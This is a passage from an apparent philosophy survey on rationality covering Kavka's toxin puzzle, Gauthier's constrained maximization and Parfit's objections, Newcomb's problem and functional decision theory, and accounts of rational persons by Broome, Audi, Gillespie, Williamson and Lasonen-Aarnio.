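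Intending to drink is harder than it sounds, even though most people would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars. By tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or have missed it, and drinking can't change that. You can see tonight that you will then have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind in the morning, you don't really intend to drink, and Kavka says that at most you intend to form that intention.

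The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, paying a hypnotist to implant the intention, or arranging to forget the relevant facts. You also can't persuade yourself that people who drink tend to win, because either nobody has had the offer before or past winners drank less often than past losers.

Kavka concludes that people cannot form intentions at will. He sees an intention as a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, so those reasons limit what someone can intend, much as evidence limits what she can believe. People usually judge an intention both by its effects and by whether the intended act is rational. In the toxin case, these two standards lead to opposite judgments.

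Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, examines a popular solution to the puzzle. It relies on the principle that if it is rational to intend to do something in certain circumstances, it is rational to do it when those circumstances arise as expected. Intending to drink the toxin is rational because the intention is worth a million dollars, so by the principle drinking it is rational too. If you can see this tonight, you can form the intention.

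Normally an intention is rational because the act is, but this principle makes the act rational because the intention is. Levy objects that the intention is rational only because it earns the money, and drinking earns nothing. The principle is another case of bootstrapping, since it lets a useful intention support a harmful act. He also considers whether intending to drink amounts to a promise to yourself. Even if it does, the promise was meant to serve your own interests, and by the afternoon not drinking serves them better.

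Someone could also deny that the intention is rational. If the billionaire paid people to believe that Paris is in Spain, they would have a reason to get themselves to believe it, but no evidence for it. Similarly, the million dollars may be a reason to get yourself to have the intention without making the intention itself rational. Either way, an intention can be worth having even if the intended act is not worth doing.

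### Why it can pay to be trustworthy

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) uses a more ordinary case, adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help first if she expects the farmer to help her in return. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about her. Once she has helped him, helping her would take work and bring him no benefit. If she can see this, she won't help, and both of them will harvest alone.

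The farmer needs to give his neighbour a sincere assurance, since he is a poor liar and she is a good judge of sincerity. He can't give one if he already knows he will have sufficient reason to break it. The person who wants the billionaire's money has the same problem.

The harvest is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Gauthier (1986) compares two ways of approaching such situations in *Morals by agreement*. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for himself, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer is willing to do her part in a fair arrangement even when she could gain by cheating. Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that she does so only if she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated, given how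 likely she thinks the others are to do their part. She therefore does not knowingly cooperate with people who will exploit her.

Suppose exploiting someone is worth 1, cooperating is worth 2/3, no cooperation is worth 1/3, and being exploited is worth 0. If nobody could tell anyone else's disposition, straightforward maximizers would do better, because they would get 1 wherever constrained maximizers got 2/3. If everyone's disposition were obvious, constrained maximizers would do better, because they would cooperate with one another and no one could exploit them.

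Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and half are straightforward maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, there is a 0.8 chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, there is a 0.2 chance that he recognises her disposition, she fails to recognise his, and he exploits her. Otherwise, nobody cooperates.

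| Who meets whom, and what happens | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximizer** | | | |
| Meets another and they cooperate | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.267 |
| Meets a straightforward maximizer who exploits her | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other meeting | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| Total | | | 0.433 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | | | |
| Meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 |
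| Any other meeting | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.300 |
| Total | | | 0.400 |

With these numbers, it is better to be constrained. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's general formulas. Let *r* be the proportion of people who are constrained, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance of exploitation when the two types meet. Let *c* be the payoff from cooperation and *n* the payoff when nobody cooperates. The expected utilities are:

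- **Constrained:** *n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*
- **Straightforward:** *n* + *rq*(1 − *n*)

The first is greater than the second when *rp*(*c* − *n*) > *rq*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*qn*. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*c* − *n*) gives the condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n* / [*r*(*c* − *n*)]

With the payoffs above, this simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*. When half the population is constrained, *p*/*q* must exceed 3, and it is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so constrained maximizers do better. If only a quarter were constrained, the ratio would have to exceed 5, and straightforward maximizers would do better, with an expected payoff of 0.367 against 0.350. Even if almost everyone were constrained, *p* would have to be more than about twice *q*. Gauthier therefore thinks it is important for people to develop their ability to detect insincerity.

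He also thinks constrained maximizers should insist on nearly fair terms. If others know that someone will accept any arrangement slightly better than no cooperation, they will offer her only that much.

The calculation holds the proportion of constrained people fixed, whatever disposition a person chooses. Franssen argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that it therefore applies only to one person joining a population of simple rule-followers, not to two rational people who each choose a disposition while taking the other's choice into account. Franssen also includes cases that the calculation omits, in which a constrained maximizer mistakes another for a straightforward maximizer and exploits him by accident.

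### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Even if the farmer is better off being constrained, he still loses by helping his neighbour once she has helped him. To show that helping is rational, Gauthier must also claim that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the person to have.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit rejects this claim. He imagines being on a desert island with someone who keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make Parfit his slave. Each can see the other's dispositions. Parfit can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, since threatening such a person is pointless, and he succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other islander threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. If Parfit ignores this threat, they will both die.

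Parfit uses this example to test three principles about when it is rational to act on a disposition:

- **(A)** It is rational if the person acquired the disposition because she reasonably believed that doing so would make her life go better.
- **(B)** It is rational if she now has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make her life go better.
- **(C)** It is rational if she has reason to believe that having the disposition is making her life go better now.

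Gauthier began with (A), which implies that Parfit should ignore the threat and die. He once accepted this conclusion but later moved to (B). Under (B), Parfit need not ignore the threat, because he learns from it that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake.

Parfit then changes the story so that ignoring threats saved his life some time ago. A rescue party has also just landed, and he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better overall, so (B) again implies that he should keep the coconut and die. It is hard to see why he should die just because the disposition was once useful.

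Principle (C) avoids this result, since the disposition is now about to kill him. But (C) no longer supports keeping every promise. Being trustworthy helps people while they are making an agreement. When the time comes to keep it, they might do better if they lost the disposition just long enough to break their promise secretly.

We can apply the same principles to the farmer and toxin cases if we suppose that the person in each case acquired a disposition to do what they said or intended, and benefited from it.

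| Does the principle support acting on the disposition? | (A) | (B) | (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the first coconut threat | Yes | No | No |
| Ignoring the threat after the disposition once saved Parfit's life | Yes | Yes | No |
| Returning the neighbour's help before moving to Florida | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drinking the toxin after receiving the money | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three principles supports helping the neighbour without also supporting dying over a coconut in at least one version of the story. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show that keeping agreements is rational.

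Gauthier might reply that a truly trustworthy person is unable to break her promise, so it can't be true that she rationally ought to. Parfit answers that, in the coconut case, his disposition might be so strong that he can't bring himself to hand the coconut over. That inability may protect him from some criticism, but it doesn't make it rational for him to bring about his own death.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks what a constrained disposition is. It might be a mechanism, such as an ingrained habit, that makes the farmer cooperate whatever he wants at the time. That would explain why he helps, but it would not make helping rational or fully voluntary. MacIntosh prefers to think of the disposition as a new preference for cooperating with people who share it. In the payoffs above, the farmer gains 1/3 by cheating a cooperative partner. If he comes to value cooperating itself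 at more than 1/3, cooperating best satisfies his own preferences.

The second interpretation makes the act easy to defend, but the farmer is no longer constrained, because he is now doing what he most wants. It also does not explain why he should keep the new preference. MacIntosh points out that the reasons for acquiring a constrained disposition are also reasons for dropping it once it has persuaded others to cooperate. A permanent disposition would persuade them more effectively, but this does not show that the acts it later leads to are rational.

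### The robber and the drug

Parfit's other main example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill Parfit's children one by one unless Parfit opens his safe. Even if Parfit opens it, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid leaving witnesses. Parfit takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats are now useless, and because Parfit can't call the police in this state, the robber has less reason to kill anyone.

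Taking the drug is rational. But under its influence Parfit beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replies that these acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit therefore adds that the robber saw him take the drug and already knows what it does, so the crazy acts have only bad effects. They still come from the best state for him to be in at that moment, so even (C) implies that they are rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and notes that even Hume required a rational act to aim at something the person wants.

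The example is a strong objection to the claim that any act produced by a useful state is rational. It is weaker against a claim limited to plans that people choose and carry out for reasons they understand. The drugged man is not carrying out a plan when he burns his manuscripts, but the farmer can remember his assurance and see why he gave it.

In his later work, Gauthier focuses on such plans and argues that the farmer should compare whole courses of action that he can choose. Giving a sincere assurance and then helping is better than harvesting alone. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be better still, but nobody can choose both together, because a sincere assurance includes an intention to keep it. The farmer has reason to help because helping is part of the best course he could choose. Gauthier allows that people may change their minds if their circumstances or values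 change, but the farmer has learned nothing new.

An objector can accept all this about the moment when the farmer gives his assurance. But two weeks later, the farmer has a new choice about whether to help, and he can no longer affect whether he got his own crops in. The objector judges the act by what it can still change, whereas Gauthier judges it by the whole course of action.

In an earlier debate about nuclear deterrence, the philosopher David Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to retaliate. Gauthier replied that anyone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the intention or disposition. He considers the acts a bad side effect, and says we can accept a policy without approving of its bad side effects.

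### Is a useful theory of rationality a true one?

Gauthier also argues that people will do better if they accept his theory. He originally began this argument with the standard view that an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the person doing it. On that view, it is rational to adopt whatever theory of rationality is best for you to hold, so if Gauthier's theory is best, it is rational to adopt it. Darwall (2022) notes that Gauthier concluded from this that his theory was correct as well as rational to accept.

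Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that the argument doesn't show Gauthier is right, whether the standard view is true or false. If the standard view is true, Gauthier's theory must be false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard view is false, it doesn't matter which theory people should believe by its standards.

Gauthier later stopped using the standard view as a starting point and argued directly that accepting his theory would be better for people. Parfit replies that this is a practical reason to believe the theory, not evidence that it is true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. Parfit adds that such a demon might reward the belief that people act rationally only if they are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie. This belief would be false even though people would benefit from holding it.

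On both theories, it is rational to acquire the disposition with the higher payoff, so comparing 0.433 with 0.400 can't settle this dispute either. Acquiring a disposition is itself an act, so on the standard view, someone should become trustworthy if that is best for her. The theories differ only on whether the acts that follow are rational.

Gauthier's practical reply is that people may find it hard to become promise-keepers if they think it would be irrational to keep a promise when doing so would be worse for them. Parfit accepts that they might need indirect methods, such as hypnosis, and that these have drawbacks, so believing Gauthier's theory might be useful to them. But this is again a reason to get people to believe the theory, and it leaves open whether the theory is true.

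### Plans and resolute choice

Some philosophers give plans authority over later choices without accepting that every act from a useful disposition is rational. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman starts from the fact that people have too little time to think through every choice when it arises, and need to coordinate their actions with other people and over time. A plan helps only if people usually stick to it, so it is reasonable to make a habit of not reconsidering plans without a good reason. Some habits of belief are likewise worth having even though they occasionally lead to mistakes.

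Bratman does not think that this stability makes it rational to drink the toxin. In later work, he asks how a person will feel about her choice when the plan is complete. Suppose a woman decides to stop after one glass of wine because she wants to work later. At dinner she prefers a second glass, but she knows that by the end of the evening she would regret having drunk it, or be glad to have refused it. This supports sticking to her plan. But the person with the toxin knows that he will regret drinking it, since he would have kept the million anyway. So Bratman can defend resisting temptation without defending drinking the toxin.

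This seems right about the two cases, but it gives little help to the farmer. If he does not care about his neighbour, he will regret spending a week on her crops. Bratman's test supports helping her only if he has another reason to be glad he did, such as valuing honesty.

In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen connects Gauthier's theory with his own account of how people make a series of choices. He distinguishes sophisticated choosers from resolute ones. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans she expects to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best overall and carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would have chosen differently without a plan.

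Ulysses was sophisticated when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them; a resolute Ulysses would not have needed the rope. McClennen argues for resoluteness because it makes such precautions unnecessary. A sophisticated farmer who wants his neighbour's help must pay a lawyer to draw up a contract with penalties. A resolute farmer can make an agreement and keep it, and he ends up better off by his own standards.

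Levy notes that McClennen treats the toxin puzzle as a coordination problem within one person. The person tonight and the person tomorrow can get a million dollars between them if the second drinks the toxin. A resolute person would drink it and end up much richer than a sophisticated one.

However, someone who forms the intention and then changes his mind gets the most, so the comparison with the sophisticated chooser does not show that drinking is the best choice in the afternoon. McClennen can correctly reply that nobody can plan to be that person, but somebody might still be in that position, with the money in his account and the vial in front of him. Resoluteness makes more sense when the later desire is a temporary temptation, because the person still has a reason to prefer the plan once the temptation passes.

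### Newcomb's problem

A similar dispute arises in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Her predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

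One way to calculate the expected payoffs is to use the probability of each prediction given your choice:

- **Taking only the closed box:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- **Taking both boxes:** 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory evaluates acts by treating your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, and it recommends taking only that box.

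Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can bring about. The predictor has already either filled the closed box or left it empty, and you can't change that now. If your credence that it contains the million is *x*, the expected payoff is $1,000,000*x* for taking only that box and $1,000,000*x* + $1,000 for taking both. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever *x* is.

People who take one box will usually leave with a million dollars, while those who take both will usually leave with a thousand. The causal theorist replies that the predictor rewards people whom she expects to choose irrationally. Those people had a better opportunity, but each of them would have received $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If you could make yourself a one-boxer before the prediction, it would be rational to do so under causal decision theory, because that would affect what the predictor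 put in the box. The causal theorist therefore recommends the disposition but calls the later act irrational, which is close to Parfit's view of trustworthiness.

### Judging the output of a decision procedure

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a different view of the later act. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), they hold that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best results. They treat the procedure as a mathematical function that takes a description of the situation and returns a choice. Other people and machines may also work out what that function would return.

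Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made an accurate model of how you decide. If your decision procedure outputs "take one box", the model will almost certainly output the same, and the closed box will contain the million. If it outputs "take both", the closed box will almost certainly be empty. Functional decision theory therefore assigns an expected value of $990,000 to taking one box and $11,000 to taking both, so it recommends taking one.

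According to the theory, your choice and the prediction are linked because both depend on the same function, not because your choice moves the money retroactively. Similarly, two calculators show the same answer to a sum, and if that answer were different, both displays would be different.

Functional decision theory also does not treat every correlation as important. Suppose a gene causes people both to like smoking and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would then be evidence that a person is more likely to get cancer, so simple versions of evidential decision theory imply that she should not smoke. Under functional decision theory, she may smoke if she enjoys it, because her genes do not depend on the output of her decision procedure.

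For the same reason, Parfit's behaviour under the drug need not be rational according to functional decision theory. The robber is responding to the drug, and burning the manuscripts does nothing to make him give up. But if the farmer's neighbour decides whether to help by accurately predicting what he will decide later, then under the theory the farmer should return her help, because her prediction depends on his decision. Functional decision theory therefore gives a more limited answer than Gauthier's principles, since it matters exactly how other people's behaviour depends on the agent's way of deciding.

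Functional decision theory's verdict on Kavka's toxin puzzle is less clear. If the scanner detects your intention by working out what you will decide tomorrow, the theory recommends drinking the toxin. But Kavka's scanner detects only what you intend at midnight, and people who win the money might not go on to drink. If your decision tomorrow is independent of what the scanner finds, the theory gives no reason to drink.

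### Objections to functional decision theory

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), describes a man deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably not exist. Since he would rather exist miserably than not exist, the theory recommends having the child. But he already exists, and his life would be better if he remained childless.

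Schwarz also discusses a blackmailer who can predict whether a politician will pay and won't bother to threaten one who would refuse. The politician benefits from being someone who would refuse. But if the threat comes anyway, refusing may ruin the politician when a small payment would have ended the matter. Functional decision theory can still recommend refusing, for much the same reason that Gauthier's early principle implied that Parfit should keep his coconut.

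William MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must choose between two boxes. The right-hand one costs $100 and the left-hand one is free. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted you would choose the right-hand box, so there is a bomb in the left. No one else is alive, so your choice can't affect your reputation or anyone else's behaviour.

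If you know that the note is true, taking the left-hand box means burning to death to save $100. Functional decision theory still recommends it, because if your procedure outputs "left", the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and put no bomb in the box. Of the people who always choose left, all but one in a trillion trillion save $100 and find no bomb.

Defenders can say that before the prediction you would have wanted to be someone who chooses left, since almost no such person ever sees a note like this. MacAskill replies that you have seen the note, so you know what each choice will bring and that one is far worse. The low chance of ending up in this position is a good reason to adopt the procedure in advance, but not to take the bomb once you know it is there.

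Yudkowsky and Soares point to how well agents who follow their theory do overall. This comparison also depends on which agents we count. Those who choose left do better across everyone the predictor studies, but among people who have read a true note about a bomb, those who choose right do better. Someone choosing a program for a limited machine might reasonably care most about the first comparison, but that does not settle which act is rational for the person holding the note.

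MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two processes compute the same function. He imagines an otherwise ordinary foreign calculator that shows a minus sign when ours would not and omits it when ours would show one. It could be computing a different function, or computing the same one and using the minus sign differently. If the answer depends on how we interpret the display, whether a predictor is running your procedure may also depend on interpretation.

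A predictor might use a cruder method and go only by nationality, having noticed that Scots usually take one box and English people usually take both. Your decision does not affect where you come from, so under functional decision theory you should take both boxes. Suppose the predictor then gradually adds information about how you think, until her method counts as a model of your decision procedure. At some point the recommendation switches to one box, even if her accuracy stays at 99%. Defenders of the theory can accept this, because they care about how a prediction depends on the agent's decision as well as how accurate it is. But they still need to say how close a model must be before it counts, since a small change in the predictor's method could otherwise decide whether taking $1,000 from an open box is rational.

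## Judging a person

The tired doctor's colleagues could call her a rational person even on the night she formed an irrational belief. They would hesitate to say the same of a second doctor on the ward, who tends to diagnose whatever illness he read about last. At lunch he reads an article on viruses. His next patient's tests point clearly to a virus, but he believes she has one only because of the article. The belief is rational for him, since his evidence supports it, but he is not rational in holding it.

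A good account of rational persons should explain why the first doctor's slip barely counts against her and the second doctor's luck barely counts in his favour. Philosophers disagree about whether such an account should begin with the person or with particular beliefs, desires and acts.

### Persons first or attitudes first

Broome begins with the person and counts an attitude as irrational if the person would be more rational without it. Audi begins instead with individual beliefs, desires and actions. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that people are rational overall when a suitable proportion of these are rational and significantly connected with one another. Such people's beliefs reflect their experience, their desires suit their experience and beliefs, and their conduct follows these often enough. We can call this an attitude-first view, after Bastian's (2022)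 thesis *Attitudes First*. Laurier likewise suggests that rationality belongs primarily to single actions and thoughts.

Broome and Audi both judge a person's rationality by facts about her attitudes. Broome defines it by requirements, most of which concern how her attitudes fit together, and he doesn't think a single attitude can be rational or irrational independently of the others. Audi thinks it can, because he thinks experience can support a belief or desire directly. If the tired doctor's belief is irrational simply because the blood test counts against it, we can judge the belief before we judge the doctor, but if its only possible fault is a clash with her other attitudes, we have to look at her whole mind first.

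Audi's account has sensible implications for both doctors. One bad belief and the prescription that followed from it make little difference to the first doctor's record. The second doctor's belief about the virus doesn't improve his record, because that belief isn't based on the test results.

It is hard to say what a "suitable proportion" is, though. A man who believes that his neighbours control the weather also knows what day it is, where he lives and how to boil an egg. If we simply count his beliefs, nearly all of them are rational. To call him irrational, we have to give some beliefs more weight than others, perhaps because they affect more of what he does.

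Audi also thinks that someone who understands that other people enjoy and suffer things as she does should, to some degree, want good things for them for their own sake. A person without this desire is not irrational in lacking it, but she falls short of what reason demands. We could not find this fault by checking her attitudes one at a time, because the fault is that an attitude is missing. The reviewer doubts that reason demands this. I can recognise that you are like me without caring about you, and people often care deeply about others who are very unlike them.

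### Ranking the states of a person

Broome points out that the word "rationality" has two uses. It can name a property that people have, as "beauty" does. "Beauty requires hard work" means that hard work is necessary for being beautiful, or more beautiful. "Rationality" can also name a source of requirements, as "the law" does, and then "rationality requires" introduces one of its rules.

Broome defines the property of being rational by the requirements that have rationality as their source. To be fully rational is to satisfy every requirement. A person is simply rational if her state comes high enough in a ranking of states from less to more rational, and irrational if it comes low enough. Broome leaves "enough" vague and thinks it depends on the context.

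To illustrate the ranking, suppose the Venice traveller is under only three requirements: he must not hold contradictory beliefs, must intend the means to his ends, and must intend what he believes he ought to do. He intends to go to Venice and believes he ought to phone his mother. In state A, he intends to buy a ticket but not to phone. In state B, he intends to phone but not to buy a ticket. In state C, he intends neither.

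| State | No contradictory beliefs | Intends the means | Intends what he believes he ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Satisfied | Satisfied | Broken |
| B | Satisfied | Broken | Satisfied |
| C | Satisfied | Broken | Broken |

He is more rational in A and in B than in C, because in each he satisfies every requirement that he satisfies in C and one more. But in each of A and B he satisfies a requirement that he breaks in the other, so ranking them depends on which of the two requirements is more important. Broome's scale of importance is inexact, and if it doesn't settle this comparison, he is not more rational in either state than in the other.

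A and B need not be equally rational either. Suppose the traveller also breaks a fourth, trivial requirement in all three states. A version of A in which he satisfies it would be more rational than A. If A and B were equally rational, this version would also be more rational than B, but we may be as unsure about that comparison as we were before.

Broome uses the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's example of Huckleberry Finn to show that someone can be more rational for breaking a requirement. Huck believes that he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, to the authorities, but he does not intend to do it, so he breaks the requirement of enkrasia. But suppose that intending to hand Jim over would conflict with many of Huck's deeply held moral beliefs, such as those about loyalty to friends. Forming the intention would then satisfy one requirement and break others. If those others together are more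 important, Huck is more rational without the intention.

In the property sense, we could then say that rationality requires Huck not to intend to hand Jim over, because he would be less rational if he did. In the source sense, there may be no such requirement, and Huck is still breaking a different one. He would probably be more rational still if he gave up his belief that he ought to hand Jim over, since that would end the conflict. If so, Broome's test implies that the belief is irrational.

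The test works less well for Tom, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly and that he himself can't. Without the last belief, the other two would fit together, so Tom would seem more rational without the most sensible of his beliefs. Broome could reply that Tom remembers falling every time he tried to fly, and that these memories would still conflict with the idea that he can. But someone who had forgotten how he learned that he can't fly would have no such memories, and his belief that he can't would still be the sensible one.

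People who have very few attitudes also pose a problem. Someone with no plans cannot fail to intend the means of carrying them out. Unless rationality requires people to have some attitudes, a person could become fully rational by believing and wanting almost nothing.

Broome's definitions are least helpful with the two doctors, because they describe a person's state of mind and not how she reached it. He thinks unconscious processes often keep people rational without effort. Someone who sees that the rain has stopped, for example, also stops believing that it is raining. She can use reasoning when such processes fail. The second doctor may therefore be as rational as anyone this afternoon, if his attitudes happen to fit together. The tired doctor's mistake makes her less rational only if her belief conflicts with something else in her mind. These definitions would do little to help a patient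 choose between the two doctors.

### Good judgment without the belief

Gillespie argues that a person can be rational about a question even if her belief about it is irrational. His example is April, an excellent reasoner who considers the evidence and correctly judges that members of all races deserve equal moral respect. She still has a biased belief from childhood that reasoning can't remove. Timmy, a doctoral student in mathematics, is in a similar position. He has excellent grades and his professors praise him. When he thinks calmly, he concludes that he is competent, but he can't stop believing that he isn't.

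Gillespie explains this by distinguishing judging, which people do, from believing, which is a state they are in. April and Timmy control their judgments better than their beliefs. He thinks they are rational because they judge well, and he does not object to calling their beliefs irrational.

Someone could reply that April must also believe that she *ought* to believe in racial equality, and that this rational belief makes her seem rational. Gillespie answers that people can follow their evidence without having any opinion about what they ought to believe. He also imagines a private investigator, Ralph, whose brain implant delays each new belief by one second. Ralph sees that the evidence supports a suspect's innocence, but lightning kills him before he comes to believe that the suspect is innocent. He still conducted the investigation rationally.

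Ralph is a good counterexample to the view that only rational beliefs can make someone rational about a question. He is less of a problem for Audi, who also counts actions, because Ralph's weighing of the evidence was an action. April is a less convincing case. If her old belief affects whom she trusts or hires, her good judgment is only part of how she thinks about race, and calling her rational about it without qualification seems too generous.

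Gillespie suggests that a person's rationality depends on whether she has good policies for forming and investigating beliefs. He draws on Bratman, who wrote that we assess an agent by looking at the processes behind an intention or act, and at the habits and dispositions those processes show. This approach fits the doctors well, because the first has good policies but failed to follow them once, while the second has a bad policy that happened to give a good result.

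### Williamson's two senses of rational belief

If dispositions matter when we judge people, they may also affect what we mean when we call a belief rational. Williamson (2017), in *Ambiguous Rationality*, argues that philosophers often confuse two meanings of "it is rational to believe *p*":

- **Content-oriented:** The person's evidence supports *p*.
- **Disposition-oriented:** In the same circumstances and with the same evidence, someone disposed to conform her beliefs to what her evidence supports would believe *p*.

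These usually give the same answer. To separate them, Williamson imagines a "brain-scrambler", a device that occasionally changes the contents of a person's short-term memory without her noticing, much as a prankster might keep altering the figures in her written calculations while she looked away. An excellent mathematician called Innocent, working under its influence, concludes that 179 both is and is not prime. The device also stops her from catching the contradiction when she checks her work.

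Suppose that any other competent person doing this calculation under the scrambler would make the same errors. Then someone with a good disposition would believe the contradiction in Innocent's circumstances, so believing it is rational in the disposition-oriented sense. It is not rational in the content-oriented sense, because no evidence could support a contradiction. The scrambler can also stop Innocent from believing a tautology, a statement that is true by logic alone. Believing the tautology is rational in the content-oriented sense, because her evidence supports it. But it is not rational in the disposition-oriented sense, because someone with a good disposition would not believe it in her circumstances.

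The argument assumes that Innocent keeps her good disposition while the scrambler is on. Williamson compares her to a fragile vase in bubble wrap, which is still fragile although it won't break when hit. He admits that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. Castles, for example, became more vulnerable when gunpowder arrived, even though their walls were unchanged. If Innocent's disposition is like that, the scrambler may take it away, and then the example no longer shows what a well-disposed person would believe.

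A published reply, *Two Questions, One Answer* (2019), argues that the disposition-oriented definition is not faithful to the idea behind it, and that replacing it with a "Disposition-Manifestation" schema is enough to avoid the ambiguity. The name suggests that we could ask what someone would believe by exercising her good disposition. That would deal with Innocent's belief in the contradiction, which comes from interference with her disposition. The tautology needs a further step. Under the scrambler she does not believe it at all, so we would have to ask what her disposition would lead her to believe if nothing interfered with it. But the answer may simply be whatever her evidence supports, and then the two senses would agree because the second restated the first.

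The case of the tired doctor shows why it matters how we describe the well-disposed person. If any careful doctor would have become sure of pneumonia after fifteen hours and three such cases, her belief seems to be rational in the disposition-oriented sense, which is a very lenient verdict. Williamson says that the person we imagine must still be rational in the circumstances in question. If a man is sensible when sober but irrational when drunk, the fact that he would start a fight when drunk does not show that doing so would be rational. So if exhaustion takes away a doctor's good disposition, we should imagine a doctor who has kept hers, and she would go by the blood test. The tired doctor's belief would be rational in this sense only if exhaustion, like the scrambler, leaves the disposition in place.

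The second doctor's belief is rational in both senses, since his evidence supports it and a careful doctor would share it. Neither sense depends on why he holds it, so we can't judge him by either.

Williamson also suggests why persons can seem to come first. People often work out what is right by imagining what someone they admire, such as Nelson Mandela, would do, and they can work out what is rational in a similar way. So we may sometimes know what a rational person would do before we know which act is rational. But he expects that the person would do the act because it is rational, rather than the act being rational because she would do it, since a rational person is someone disposed to believe what her evidence supports. This weakens one reason for accepting Broome's order, because the usefulness of imagining a rational person does not show that attitudes get their rationality from persons.

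Confusing the two senses can also distort theories of evidence. Suppose a brain in a vat has the same dispositions as you and falsely believes that it has hands. It believes what a well-disposed thinker would believe in its circumstances. If that guaranteed that its evidence supported the belief, its evidence would support the same beliefs as yours, and it would be hard to deny that you and the brain have the same evidence. Williamson denies that you do, because he thinks a person's evidence is what she knows, and you know that you have hands.

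Cohen and Comesaña defend the traditional view that a rational belief can be false. In their example, which Williamson quotes, you seem to see a red table, everyone around you says they see one, and you have no sign of a trick. They say you would be irrational not to believe the table is there, even if it isn't. Williamson can agree that anyone with good dispositions would believe it, while leaving open whether your evidence supports it. But the example makes his view of evidence less attractive, because many people would say you have excellent evidence that the table is there.

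### Criticising a disposition

Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *Coherence as Competence*, thinks that dispositions explain much of philosophers' criticism of incoherence. In one example, Jay and Ray both believe, against their evidence, that global warming is a hoax, but Ray also believes that he shouldn't believe this, given his evidence. Ray seems to have an additional, more blatant fault. The usual explanation is that he breaks a requirement of structural rationality.

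Lasonen-Aarnio replies that people can break such requirements without seeming blatantly irrational. For example, Ace believes both a claim and its negation, but he has no way of discovering the second belief. Di holds two contradictory beliefs because careful philosophical study has convinced her that a few contradictions are true, including this one. Broome allows for people like Di by forbidding contradictory beliefs only when the person does not think the claim is special. Lasonen-Aarnio suspects there is no principled place to stop making such exceptions. She also argues that people can be open to the same kind of criticism without breaking any of the usual requirements.

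Her own explanation is that incoherent people typically display bad dispositions that would lead them into obvious mistakes in many other situations. This helps with Ace, because nobody could be disposed to correct only beliefs she had no way of detecting.

In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio judges a disposition by the average value of its results across the relevant situations in which it would operate, weighted by each situation's relevance. She compares it with the other dispositions that a human being could have shown instead. She evaluates a belief positively if the disposition behind it is the best of these or close to it.

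Her main example is Lobelia, who is working through real forensic cases in a mountain hut and correctly concludes that Penelope committed a crime. A friend, an expert in expedition medicine, then tells Lobelia that a lack of oxygen is probably impairing her reasoning. The friend is wrong. Lobelia's reasoning was perfect, and she ignores the warning and keeps her belief.

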